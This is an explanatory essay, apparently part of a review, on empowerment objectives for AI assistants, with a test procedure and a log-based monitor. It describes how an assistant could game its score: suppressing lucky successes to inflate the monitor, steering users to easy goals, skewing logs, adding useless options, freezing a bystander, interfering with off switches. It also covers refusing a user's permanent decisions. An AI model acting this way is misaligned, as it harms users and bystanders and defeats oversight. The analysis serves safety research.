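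Most of the "humans" in this work were language models. Gemma-3-27B-it wrote the 4,138 programs in the training data and played the programmer in the main simulation, which used 554 competition problems. Assistants trained on continuations chosen with the likelihood threshold raised the programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline trained on continuations chosen without it. They also did better than the baseline when Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct played the programmer, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on the same model writing the training programs and playing the programmer.

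Ellis and colleagues then tested the assistant on 18 people. Each worked alone on a Python problem for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One was the trained assistant, and the other was an untrained model whose suggestions stopped after 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

| | Trained assistant | Untrained, 20-token limit |
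|---|---|---|
| Preferred for use in practice | 78% | 22% |
| More relevant suggestions | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference corresponds to 14 people out of 18. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives 0.031. The difference in relevance was not significant.

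Participants deleted 26% fewer characters per accepted suggestion with the trained assistant than with the other, but its suggestions were also 47% shorter. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from the trained assistant and 16% of the text they accepted from the other. They may have liked the trained assistant only because it interrupted them less. Comparing it with an untrained model limited to shorter and less frequent suggestions would help test this.

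The threshold also changed between the two parts. In the simulation, a continuation had to be at least 80% likely. For the user study, Ellis and colleagues lowered the threshold to about 6% because people in a pilot tended to prefer that version. (For a 12-token suggestion, 6% still averages 79% per token.) As with the moon lander, the version people liked depended on a setting chosen with their help.

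This assistant had hardly any opportunity to game its objective. It learned from a fixed collection of programs and never received reward for what a user did next, so training could not have reinforced making the user dependent or indecisive. This is an advantage of the method, but it also means the good results are no evidence about assistants that learn by trial and error.

### When helping one person costs another

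All these experiments involved only the assistant and the one person it was meant to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander whom the assistant's objective leaves out.

The experiment takes place in a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest route to a goal square, earn a point on arrival and receive a new goal. The assistant doesn't see the goals. In training, its reward at every step is the user's empowerment score. The researchers calculate the bystander's score only afterwards.

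The paper defines this score as effective empowerment under the policies that everyone actually follows, but the algorithm it gives is simpler. It tries each possible first action equally often, lets everyone move at random for two more steps, and measures how much knowing the first action helps predict where the person ends up.

In a one-step version of the score, a person can move in four directions or stay put. On open floor, the five actions lead to five different squares, so the score is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corridor, three of the five actions leave him where he is, and the score is 1.37 bits. In a dead end it is 0.72 bits, and if boxes surround him it is zero. An assistant that puts a box at one end of his corridor therefore cuts his score by about half.

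Yang and colleagues say an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total score over an episode is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and trained each kind with two objectives.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Occupies a square, pushes boxes | 43% | 49% |
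| Occupies a square, pushes and pulls boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Has no body, moves any box | 31% | 58% |
| Has no body, moves any box, can freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Under the empowerment objective, the bystander lost power in 27% to 56% of layouts. The paper's headline range of 27% to 96% also includes results for goal inference. The standard error for these figures is up to 5 percentage points.

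The definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant that affected the bystander only by chance would disempower him in about half the layouts. The rates of 43% and 56% don't differ clearly from that. They show that loss is common when the objective ignores him, but not that helping the user tends to harm him. The average size of the change would be better evidence on that question. The 96% rate is clearly above half, and the 27% and 31% rates are clearly below it.

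Whether the trained assistant counts as disempowering the bystander also depends on comparing it with a random assistant. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner, and the trained assistant leaves it there because the user's goal never appears in that corner. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, so the trained one counts as disempowering the bystander, even though he is no worse off than he would be with no assistant.

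In other layouts the assistant did the damage itself. One assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another pushed and pulled boxes into a narrow gap and stood in the gap. This second behaviour varied a lot between training runs, so it may be partly due to chance.

The paper also gives a general condition under which the bystander ends up with less power. Call a move a trade-off if it raises the user's long-run score and lowers the bystander's by at least δ bits. If the trained assistant makes more such moves than the random one, by a discounted total of η, the bystander loses at least η × δ bits from them. He has less power overall if the assistant's other moves give him back less than that. For example, if four extra moves each take half a bit from him, he is worse off unless he gains at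 least 2 bits elsewhere. The condition follows almost directly from the definitions and doesn't predict how often trade-offs arise, but it directs attention to places where they are likely, such as a single passage that the assistant can close in the user's favour.

The two objectives produced the most different results when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that infers the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes him to stop them. The empowerment score already assumes that he moves at random, so they think the assistant plans around him instead. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the bystander's safety depends on how the score models him, and making that model more realistic could change the result even if the rest of the objective stayed the same.

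### What joint empowerment costs the user

An obvious fix is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment scores. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts, in which a person had to fetch a key before entering the goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. (This rate is much higher than those in the table, but the layouts were different.) Maximising the sum instead raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

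Across the 106 layouts, the user's reward fell significantly while the bystander's rose (p < 0.001 for both). The paper doesn't report the average size of her loss. In the one layout it shows in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

Suppose a box can stand in one of two places. In the first, the user has open floor and the bystander is in a dead end, so their one-step scores are 2.32 and 0.72 bits, a total of 3.04. In the second, the user is in a corridor and the bystander has open floor, so their scores are 1.37 and 2.32 bits, a total of 3.69. An assistant that serves only the user picks the first place. One that maximises the sum picks the second, which lowers the user's score by 0.95 bits and raises the bystander's by 1.60. If the designer gives the bystander's bits a smaller weight, this second assistant switches to the first place when that weight falls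 below 0.59.

Yang and colleagues point out that there is no correct weight to look up, and that with several bystanders the assistant would need to know what actions each of them can take. In a plain sum, the number of bystanders also matters. If ten bystanders each gain a quarter of a bit when the assistant boxes the user in completely, the sum favours doing so, because their total gain of 2.5 bits is more than the 2.32 bits she loses. Heitzig and Potham's objective partly guards against this by giving more weight to whoever has the least power, but Yang and colleagues don't include it in their experiments.

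### How often two measures choose the same state

Training an assistant for every measure would be slow. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used a quicker test that needs no assistant: they compared how the measures rank states in random environments, with 50,000 states in all. The same state ranked highest for both empowerment and goal revelation (how much outcomes reveal about the goal a person is pursuing) in 57.8% of environments.

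The two measures agreed far more often than chance would predict, although the paper likens their agreement to a coin flip. Two measures that chose independently among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time. When the measures chose different states, the choices were usually close. On average, the state with the most goal revelation ranked at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

Empowerment and goal revelation can disagree. Suppose a person is equally likely to want any of five rooms. In the first building, two doors work perfectly and the other three rooms are out of reach, so empowerment is 1 bit. If she wants an unreachable room, she has no reason to prefer either door. If she always takes the first door in those cases, four of the five goals lead to the same behaviour, and goal revelation is only 0.72 bits. The second building has a door for each room, which leads to that room 70%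 of the time and to each of the others 7.5% of the time. Both measures are then 0.84 bits. Empowerment is therefore higher in the first building, but goal revelation is higher in the second, where she reaches the room she wants 70% of the time instead of 40%.

This set-up favours agreement between empowerment and goal revelation, because it has no useless options like the toggles and no scrambled controls, and the simulated person always takes the best action for her goal. Even so, the average rank correlation between them fell from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions, and the real world has many more of both.

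### A monitor computed from interaction logs

The monitor that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose for systems in use combines its two statistics into a lower limit on goal revelation. Divide the log into windows, in each of which the person pursues one of N listed goals. Let P be the share of windows in which she attains the goal she is pursuing, and K the average number of listed goals that are true of a window, whether she wanted them or not. A goal picked at random is then met with probability Q = K/N, and

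goal revelation ≥ P × log₂(P / Q) + (1 − P) × log₂((1 − P) / (1 − Q))

The right-hand side measures how far her success departs from what chance would give. Suppose there are 16 goals, she succeeds 80% of the time, and an average window meets 1.5 goals. Then Q is 0.094, and the limit is

0.8 × log₂(8.53) + 0.2 × log₂(0.221) = 2.47 − 0.44 = 2.04 bits (after rounding)

out of a possible log₂ 16 = 4. If her success rate drops to 50%, the limit drops to 0.78 bits. With 400 independent windows, the sampling error on the 80% is about 4 percentage points either way, which puts the limit between 1.83 and 2.26 bits. That is precise enough to notice a serious decline.

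The monitor's advantage over most measures in this field is that it describes the real person and needs no model of her. But somebody has to record which goal she was pursuing, and the formula assumes that all goals are equally common. Suppose a machine offers 16 drinks but serves tea whatever anyone presses, and 80% of customers want tea. Using the raw success rate of 80% gives 2.50 bits, although the customers' choices have no effect. Averaging the success rates for the 16 drinks with equal weight gives 1/16, and the limit is correctly zero.

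The limit also rises as success moves away from chance in either direction. If every window meets 12 of the 16 goals but never the one the person is pursuing, the limit is 2 bits, almost as high as for the system with 80% success. Anyone reading the monitor therefore has to check that P is larger than Q.

The result must not become a training signal. An assistant with this reward could leave success at 80% and prevent anything else on the list from going well by chance. This would lower K from 1.5 to 1 and raise the limit from 2.04 to 2.50 bits, so the assistant would earn reward by depriving people of benefits they would otherwise get by luck. It could also steer people towards easy goals or influence how the log records what they wanted. As long as the monitor has no effect on training, none of this would increase its reward.

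### A test procedure

To test whether a trained assistant is gaming its objective, a designer can combine the useful parts of these experiments. The designer can first compare the score with the number of goals people attain at several stages of training. The testers should assign some of the goals, so that the test covers ones people don't usually have, and run the same tasks with a random assistant and with no assistant. A score that rises while attainment stays flat or falls suggests gaming. If neither rises, the training has probably failed. The Cramped Room result would have been much easier to interpret if both measures had been tracked during training.

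Next, the testers switch the assistant off and leave the world as it is. They need to measure the person's performance before the assistant arrives, while it is working, and after it is removed, to separate what it added from what she can no longer do alone. Since people improve with practice, a second group should spend the same time on the tasks without help. This takes more data than the user studies above collected. To detect a fall in unaided success from 80% to 70% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the testers need about 290 independent attempts in each group. They should also have people use the ordinary off switch while the assistant is in the middle of a task, and record whether the assistant interferes.

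Testers should check separately for changes in the person's behaviour, because she can keep attaining most of her goals while losing interest in harder ones. Before and after a period with the assistant, they can record what she wants, what she believes about the people around her and which decisions she is putting off. If they are measuring effective empowerment, they should also report the entropy of her actions. If that entropy accounts for the rise in the score and she attains no more goals than before, the assistant may have made her less sure what she wants to do.

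Recomputing the score with a different human model takes little work because it needs no new trials. The alternatives should include a model of someone who doesn't know how things work and a model of someone who makes more mistakes, and the testers should choose them before seeing any results. In the earlier menu example, correcting the model cut the score for 147 options from 5.22 bits to 1.10. A gap of that size means that the score depends on the human model.

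Finally, the testers should measure the power and attained goals of everyone else who shares the space, and compare the results under the trained assistant with those under a random assistant and with no assistant. They should report how much each bystander gained or lost, and how many lost something.

The table shows how much of this the four sets of experiments with trained assistants included.

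| Test | Du and colleagues | Myers and colleagues | Ellis and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success measured separately from the score | Yes | Yes | Yes, in simulation | Yes |
| Assistant switched off afterwards | No | No | No | No |
| Person's wants and beliefs before and after | No | No | No | No |
| Same assistant scored with another human model | No | No | No | No |
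| Effect on bystanders | No | No | No | Yes |

Ellis and colleagues came closest to running the second test, because their participants worked alone for 25 minutes. But they did so before using the assistant, so the study can't show whether the assistant left anyone less able to program.

### Gaming routes that these experiments leave untested

None of the four tests gave an assistant a choice between a reliable world and a noisier or more sensitive one. The moon lander test came closest, and its copilot made the craft steadier. None of the tests offered useless options that could compete with useful ones either. In Yang and colleagues' grids, the score depends only on where a person can stand, so a board of toggles would not have raised it. The preference for toggles over open rooms is a mathematical result that no trained assistant could have confirmed in these tests. The only evidence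 with people on scrambled controls comes from Reddy and colleagues' rotated mouse experiment, in which the system searched through a list of mappings and did not learn to assist.

The experiments also did not test for dependence, because nobody removed the assistant after people had grown used to it. The studies of lost skill used assistants with other objectives. No trained assistant in these experiments controlled its own off switch.

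Manipulation is untested because the simulated people had fixed ways of acting, so no assistant could have persuaded them of anything. The moon-lander copilot was the only assistant that learned by trial and error while real people used it, and it could influence them only through the way the craft moved over 50 games. An assistant that talks to its user for months has far more opportunity to change what she believes or wants.

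Two further gaps concern the human model and the goal family. In Myers and colleagues' experiments, the assistant could in principle have shaped the estimator behind its score, but it had no way to gain bits by looking away. None of the four studies trained an assistant to maximise individual power, so the weaknesses of that objective, such as a goal listed sixteen times or a useful lie in a stag hunt, are still only predictions from the formula.

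## Deciding how hard the assistant should pursue the objective

After choosing a formula and a human model, a designer still has to decide how strongly the assistant should act on the score. The assistant could always take the highest-scoring action, favor higher-scoring actions without always taking the top one, or weigh the score against other aims. The choice depends on how far human empowerment can be trusted as a goal, and people disagree about that.

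### Is empowerment nearly enough?

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) argues that an AI that maximises people's long-term empowerment wouldn't need a detailed model of their values. The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that nearly all long-term goals call for the same early steps. Someone who wants to found a school and someone who wants to sail round the world both need money and good health first. With a long enough planning horizon, Cannell says, the best plan for almost any set of values is close to the best plan for gaining power. He adds that people's values change, so errors in a learned model of them grow over time, whereas power stays useful.

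He cites the grid-world experiments of Franzmeyer and colleagues as evidence. An assistant that looked only a few steps ahead blocked the person's way into a tunnel, because a tunnel offers few options. An assistant that looked further ahead stepped aside, so the person could reach a large reward at the far end.

The argument works best for the early part of a plan. Two people with different aims may both save for twenty years, after which one buys a boat and the other builds a school. An assistant that maximises empowerment will help them save, but its objective gives it no reason to help either of them spend the money.

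Stephen Zhao, who had considered doing research on human empowerment, objects in the comments that people don't want as much power as possible at every moment, because at some point they want to commit to a decision and accept what follows. His examples include tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who volunteer to be tied to a tree.

Cannell partly agrees. He says empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people value, hence the "almost" in his title. He thinks an AI could learn the short-term part from people, and he expects that to be easier. He also thinks many apparent sacrifices are really exchanges. The submarine passengers spend money but gain a story to share with friends. He accepts that an expensive meal eaten alone at home is mostly a loss of power. He suggests matching an AI's discount rate to people's so that it tolerates some losses.

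That suggestion helps only in some cases. Suppose a trip gives someone 1 extra bit of power this year, through the people she meets, but leaves her with 0.2 bits less in every later year because she has less money. With a discount factor of γ, the later losses add up to 0.2 × γ/(1 − γ). That is 0.8 bits at γ = 0.8, so the assistant supports the trip, but 1.8 bits at γ = 0.9, so it opposes the trip. The meal never gives her any power, so no discount factor makes the assistant accept it. Zhao similarly says that an AI with a short cut-off date is short-sighted, while one with a long cut-off date never lets people spend their money.

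Cannell and Zhao also disagree about the moon-lander copilot that hovered when its empowerment bonus was too large. Cannell blames a badly chosen setting and a game that was too short. Zhao replies that human empowerment was supposed to be safe to maximise, and that a target isn't safe if it does harm when the assistant pursues it too hard. He expects the same problem even with a careful definition of empowerment, though he would be happy to be proven wrong.

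Zhao has the stronger argument here, because a designer needs some count of successes, such as landings, to find a good setting. But his examples don't prove that every definition would fail, and the copilot maximised only a rough stand-in for empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the three measures they compare is a safe objective by itself.

The example Zhao finds most telling is a person who decides, after a very long life, that she wants to die. An AI that maximises her empowerment would oppose this whatever her reasons. Cannell accepts that, and argues that any fully aligned AI would also prevent suicide, because the wish comes from suffering and nearly everyone would prefer relief to death if relief were available. This is a good reason for an AI to offer help. But although maximising empowerment usually leads to the same actions as good care, it doesn't take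 her suffering into account, so the AI would oppose her just as strongly if no relief existed. Several countries allow assisted dying in some such cases.

Another commenter asked how the formula would distinguish between an AI that spends Monday gathering resources for someone and one that spends it making her want power more, so that she gathers more herself from Tuesday on. Cannell replies that an AI more capable than people would get better results by producing the wealth itself. That may be true, but then only the relative efficiency of the two methods protects her, as with the promise and the lie in the stag hunt.

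Cannell also argues that most technical objections apply equally to a selfish AI that seeks its own power, so developers of powerful AI will have to solve them anyway. For example, measured by channel capacity, a person already controls billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, because typing the right string of characters would give her access to it, even though she has no way to work out the string. A selfish AI that made this mistake about itself would discover it when it tried to spend the money, but an assistant that makes the mistake about a person may never discover it, because she never tries.

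### Soft maximisation

Heitzig and Potham don't want the assistant to maximise outright. Under their rule, the assistant chooses among its actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores:

probability of action a ∝ 2^(βᵣ × Q(a))

Here Q(a) is the long-term human power, in bits, that the assistant expects after action a. The parameter βᵣ sets how strongly the assistant favours actions with higher Q(a), and is separate from β, the person's rationality. At βᵣ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as βᵣ grows the assistant comes closer to always taking the action with the highest Q(a). The paper argues against going that far because the assistant's model may be wrong and the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, so the top action may only *seem* empowering.

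Suppose the assistant has two actions. One is honest, and the other is gamed: it scores g bits higher but does the person no good. Then

chance of the gamed action = 1 / (1 + 2^(−βᵣ × g))

| βᵣ | Gap of 0.1 bits | Gap of 1 bit | Gap of 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 51.7% | 58.6% |
| 1 | 51.7% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| 5 | 58.6% | 97.0% | over 99.99% |
| Always the top action | 100% | 100% | 100% |

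Soft maximisation helps when gaming the objective scores only slightly higher than not gaming it. If the gap is 0.1 bits and βᵣ is 5, the assistant games the objective 59% of the time, while a strict maximiser would always game it.

Limiting βᵣ gives almost no protection when the gamed action scores 5 bits higher than the honest one. At βᵣ = 1, the gamed action is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as the honest one, so the assistant takes it 97% of the time. To bring that below 60%, the designer would have to set βᵣ below about 0.12. The assistant would then be nearly useless, because it would choose an action that really gives the person 1 bit over one that gives her nothing only 52% of the time. No setting brings the gamed action below 50%, because the rule never makes a higher-scoring action less likely than a lower-scoring one. If the choice comes up ten times, even an assistant that picks at random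 has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of never gaming.

Gaps of this size are easy to find. The board of toggles scores 5.3 bits higher on empowerment than the open rooms, so at βᵣ = 1 the assistant would block the rooms 97.5% of the time.

Adding honest alternatives does make gaming less likely. With 100 honest actions that all score the same, the chance of the gamed action at βᵣ = 1 falls to 32/132, or 24%. But with 100 ways to game and one honest action, the chance of gaming is 99.97%. The result depends partly on how finely the designer divides up the assistant's actions, much as individual power depends on how finely someone lists the goals.

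A low βᵣ also makes the assistant more likely to do harm that it can foresee. Suppose it estimates that one of two actions would leave the person 3 bits worse off than the other. It takes the worse action about 0.003% of the time at βᵣ = 5 and 11% of the time at βᵣ = 1. The designer therefore wants a high βᵣ to limit harms that the score counts, but a low βᵣ to limit harms that it misses. Heitzig and Potham describe this trade-off but don't recommend a value for βᵣ.

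The proofs about binding commitments and the pause button also assume an assistant that always takes the highest-scoring action. A working pause button adds 1 bit to the person's power. If she would hardly ever use it and the assistant decides once and for all whether to enable it, a strict maximiser enables it, but an assistant with βᵣ = 1 leaves it disabled one time in three.

### Adding a bonus to a task reward

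Another option is the bonus that Du and colleagues used, with a weight c:

reward = task reward + c × the person's empowerment

If the empowerment bonus has a small weight, the assistant has little reason to neglect the task to raise its score. But the weight has to be large enough for the bonus to have any effect.

Suppose finishing an errand earns the assistant 1 unit of reward. Clearing an obstacle along the way would give the person 1 bit of empowerment but reduce the reward by 0.1 units because of the delay, so the assistant clears it only if the weight on empowerment, c, is above 0.1. A gamed action would add 5 bits but leave the errand undone, so the assistant prefers it only if c is above 0.2. Any weight between 0.1 and 0.2 therefore gets the assistant to clear the obstacle without gaming the objective. If the gamed action added 20 bits, however, the assistant would prefer it whenever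 c was above 0.05, so any weight high enough to get the assistant to clear the obstacle would also lead it to game the objective.

A weight that is safe for a short task may give the assistant a reason to drag out a long one, because in this design the assistant receives the bonus at every step, while many tasks give a reward only on completion. Someone also has to write the task reward, which is reasonable for a copilot with one known job but difficult for an assistant that is supposed to help with anything.

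### Using human power as a constraint

The designer could instead forbid the assistant to reduce human power and let it follow instructions within that limit. The assistant would then have no incentive to add extra bits. If both actions in the earlier example meet the limit, it has no reason to prefer the gamed one, even if that action scores 5 bits higher.

Heitzig and Potham sketch one such rule. An action is permissible if the future it leads to is expected to be at least as good as one in which human power stays at its present level for ever. For one person, and with their exponential cost, this means

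expected sum over t of γᵗ × 2^(−bits at step t) ≤ 2^(−bits now) / (1 − γ)

Because the rule covers the whole future, it allows temporary losses of power. Suppose a person has 3 bits of power and asks for help with a course that would leave her with 2 bits while she studies and 4 bits afterwards. At γ = 0.99, the assistant may help if the course takes 40 steps or fewer. A rule that her power must never fall would forbid helping with such a course, however short.

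A decision that permanently leaves her with fewer options still fails the test, so the assistant would refuse to help with it however sure she was. Heitzig and Potham also warn that a requirement of this kind may be impossible to meet. If she is going to lose 1 bit to an illness whatever the assistant does, the assistant may have no permissible action. The designer could avoid this by comparing each action with what would happen if the assistant did nothing.

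The constraint doesn't remove every reason to game the score, either. Suppose an instruction would reduce the human's real power by 3 bits, so the assistant may not carry it out. If the assistant also sets up something useless that adds 5 bits to the score, the total rises by 2 bits and the instruction becomes permissible. An assistant rewarded for following instructions would then game the score to make them permissible.

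### Mixing in goal inference

Both sides of the forum dispute considered combining empowerment with some knowledge of what people want. Zhao imagined an assistant with one mode for empowering the person and another for helping with an inferred goal, plus a component that detects when the person means to commit to something. He expected this design to cause many other problems.

Du and colleagues suggest combining goal inference with empowerment because the two methods fail in different situations. In their grid world, the goal-inferring assistant got stuck after blocking the person's goal. Switching to empowerment would have solved the problem, since moving the block away would have given her more places to go.

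Heitzig and Potham mention learned goal weights. An assistant that learns these weights slowly behaves almost like a pure empowerer, and faster learning gradually shifts it until it behaves almost like an assistant that serves an inferred goal. Learning would make it more willing to help the human with a decision that closes off options, once it was confident that she wanted that. But learning also brings back the errors of goal inference and the incentive to change what people want.

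The exponent ζ also causes a new problem in the mixture. Suppose the assistant can either make the door to the first of four rooms work perfectly and shut the other three, or keep all four working 80% of the time. It believes with probability q that she wants the first room. At ζ = 2, the weighted sum is q for the single door and 0.8² = 0.64 for all four, so the assistant shuts the other doors once q exceeds 64%. If q is 70%, this gives her a 70% chance of reaching the room she wants, when she could have had 80%. At ζ = 1, the assistant would shut the other doors only once q exceeded 80%, which is the right threshold if all that matters is whether she reaches the room she wants. With equal weights on the four rooms, it would keep all four doors working at either value of ζ.

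### Finding out how much gaming could pay

To choose βᵣ or the bonus weight c, a designer needs to know how far a gamed action could outscore an honest one, and none of the formulas gives that number. Independent red-teaming, which Heitzig and Potham rank above the other research they call for, could help find it. A red team could report the largest gap it finds between an action's score and its real benefit to the person. If that gap is several bits, lowering βᵣ won't be enough, and the designer needs to repair the score or the human model.
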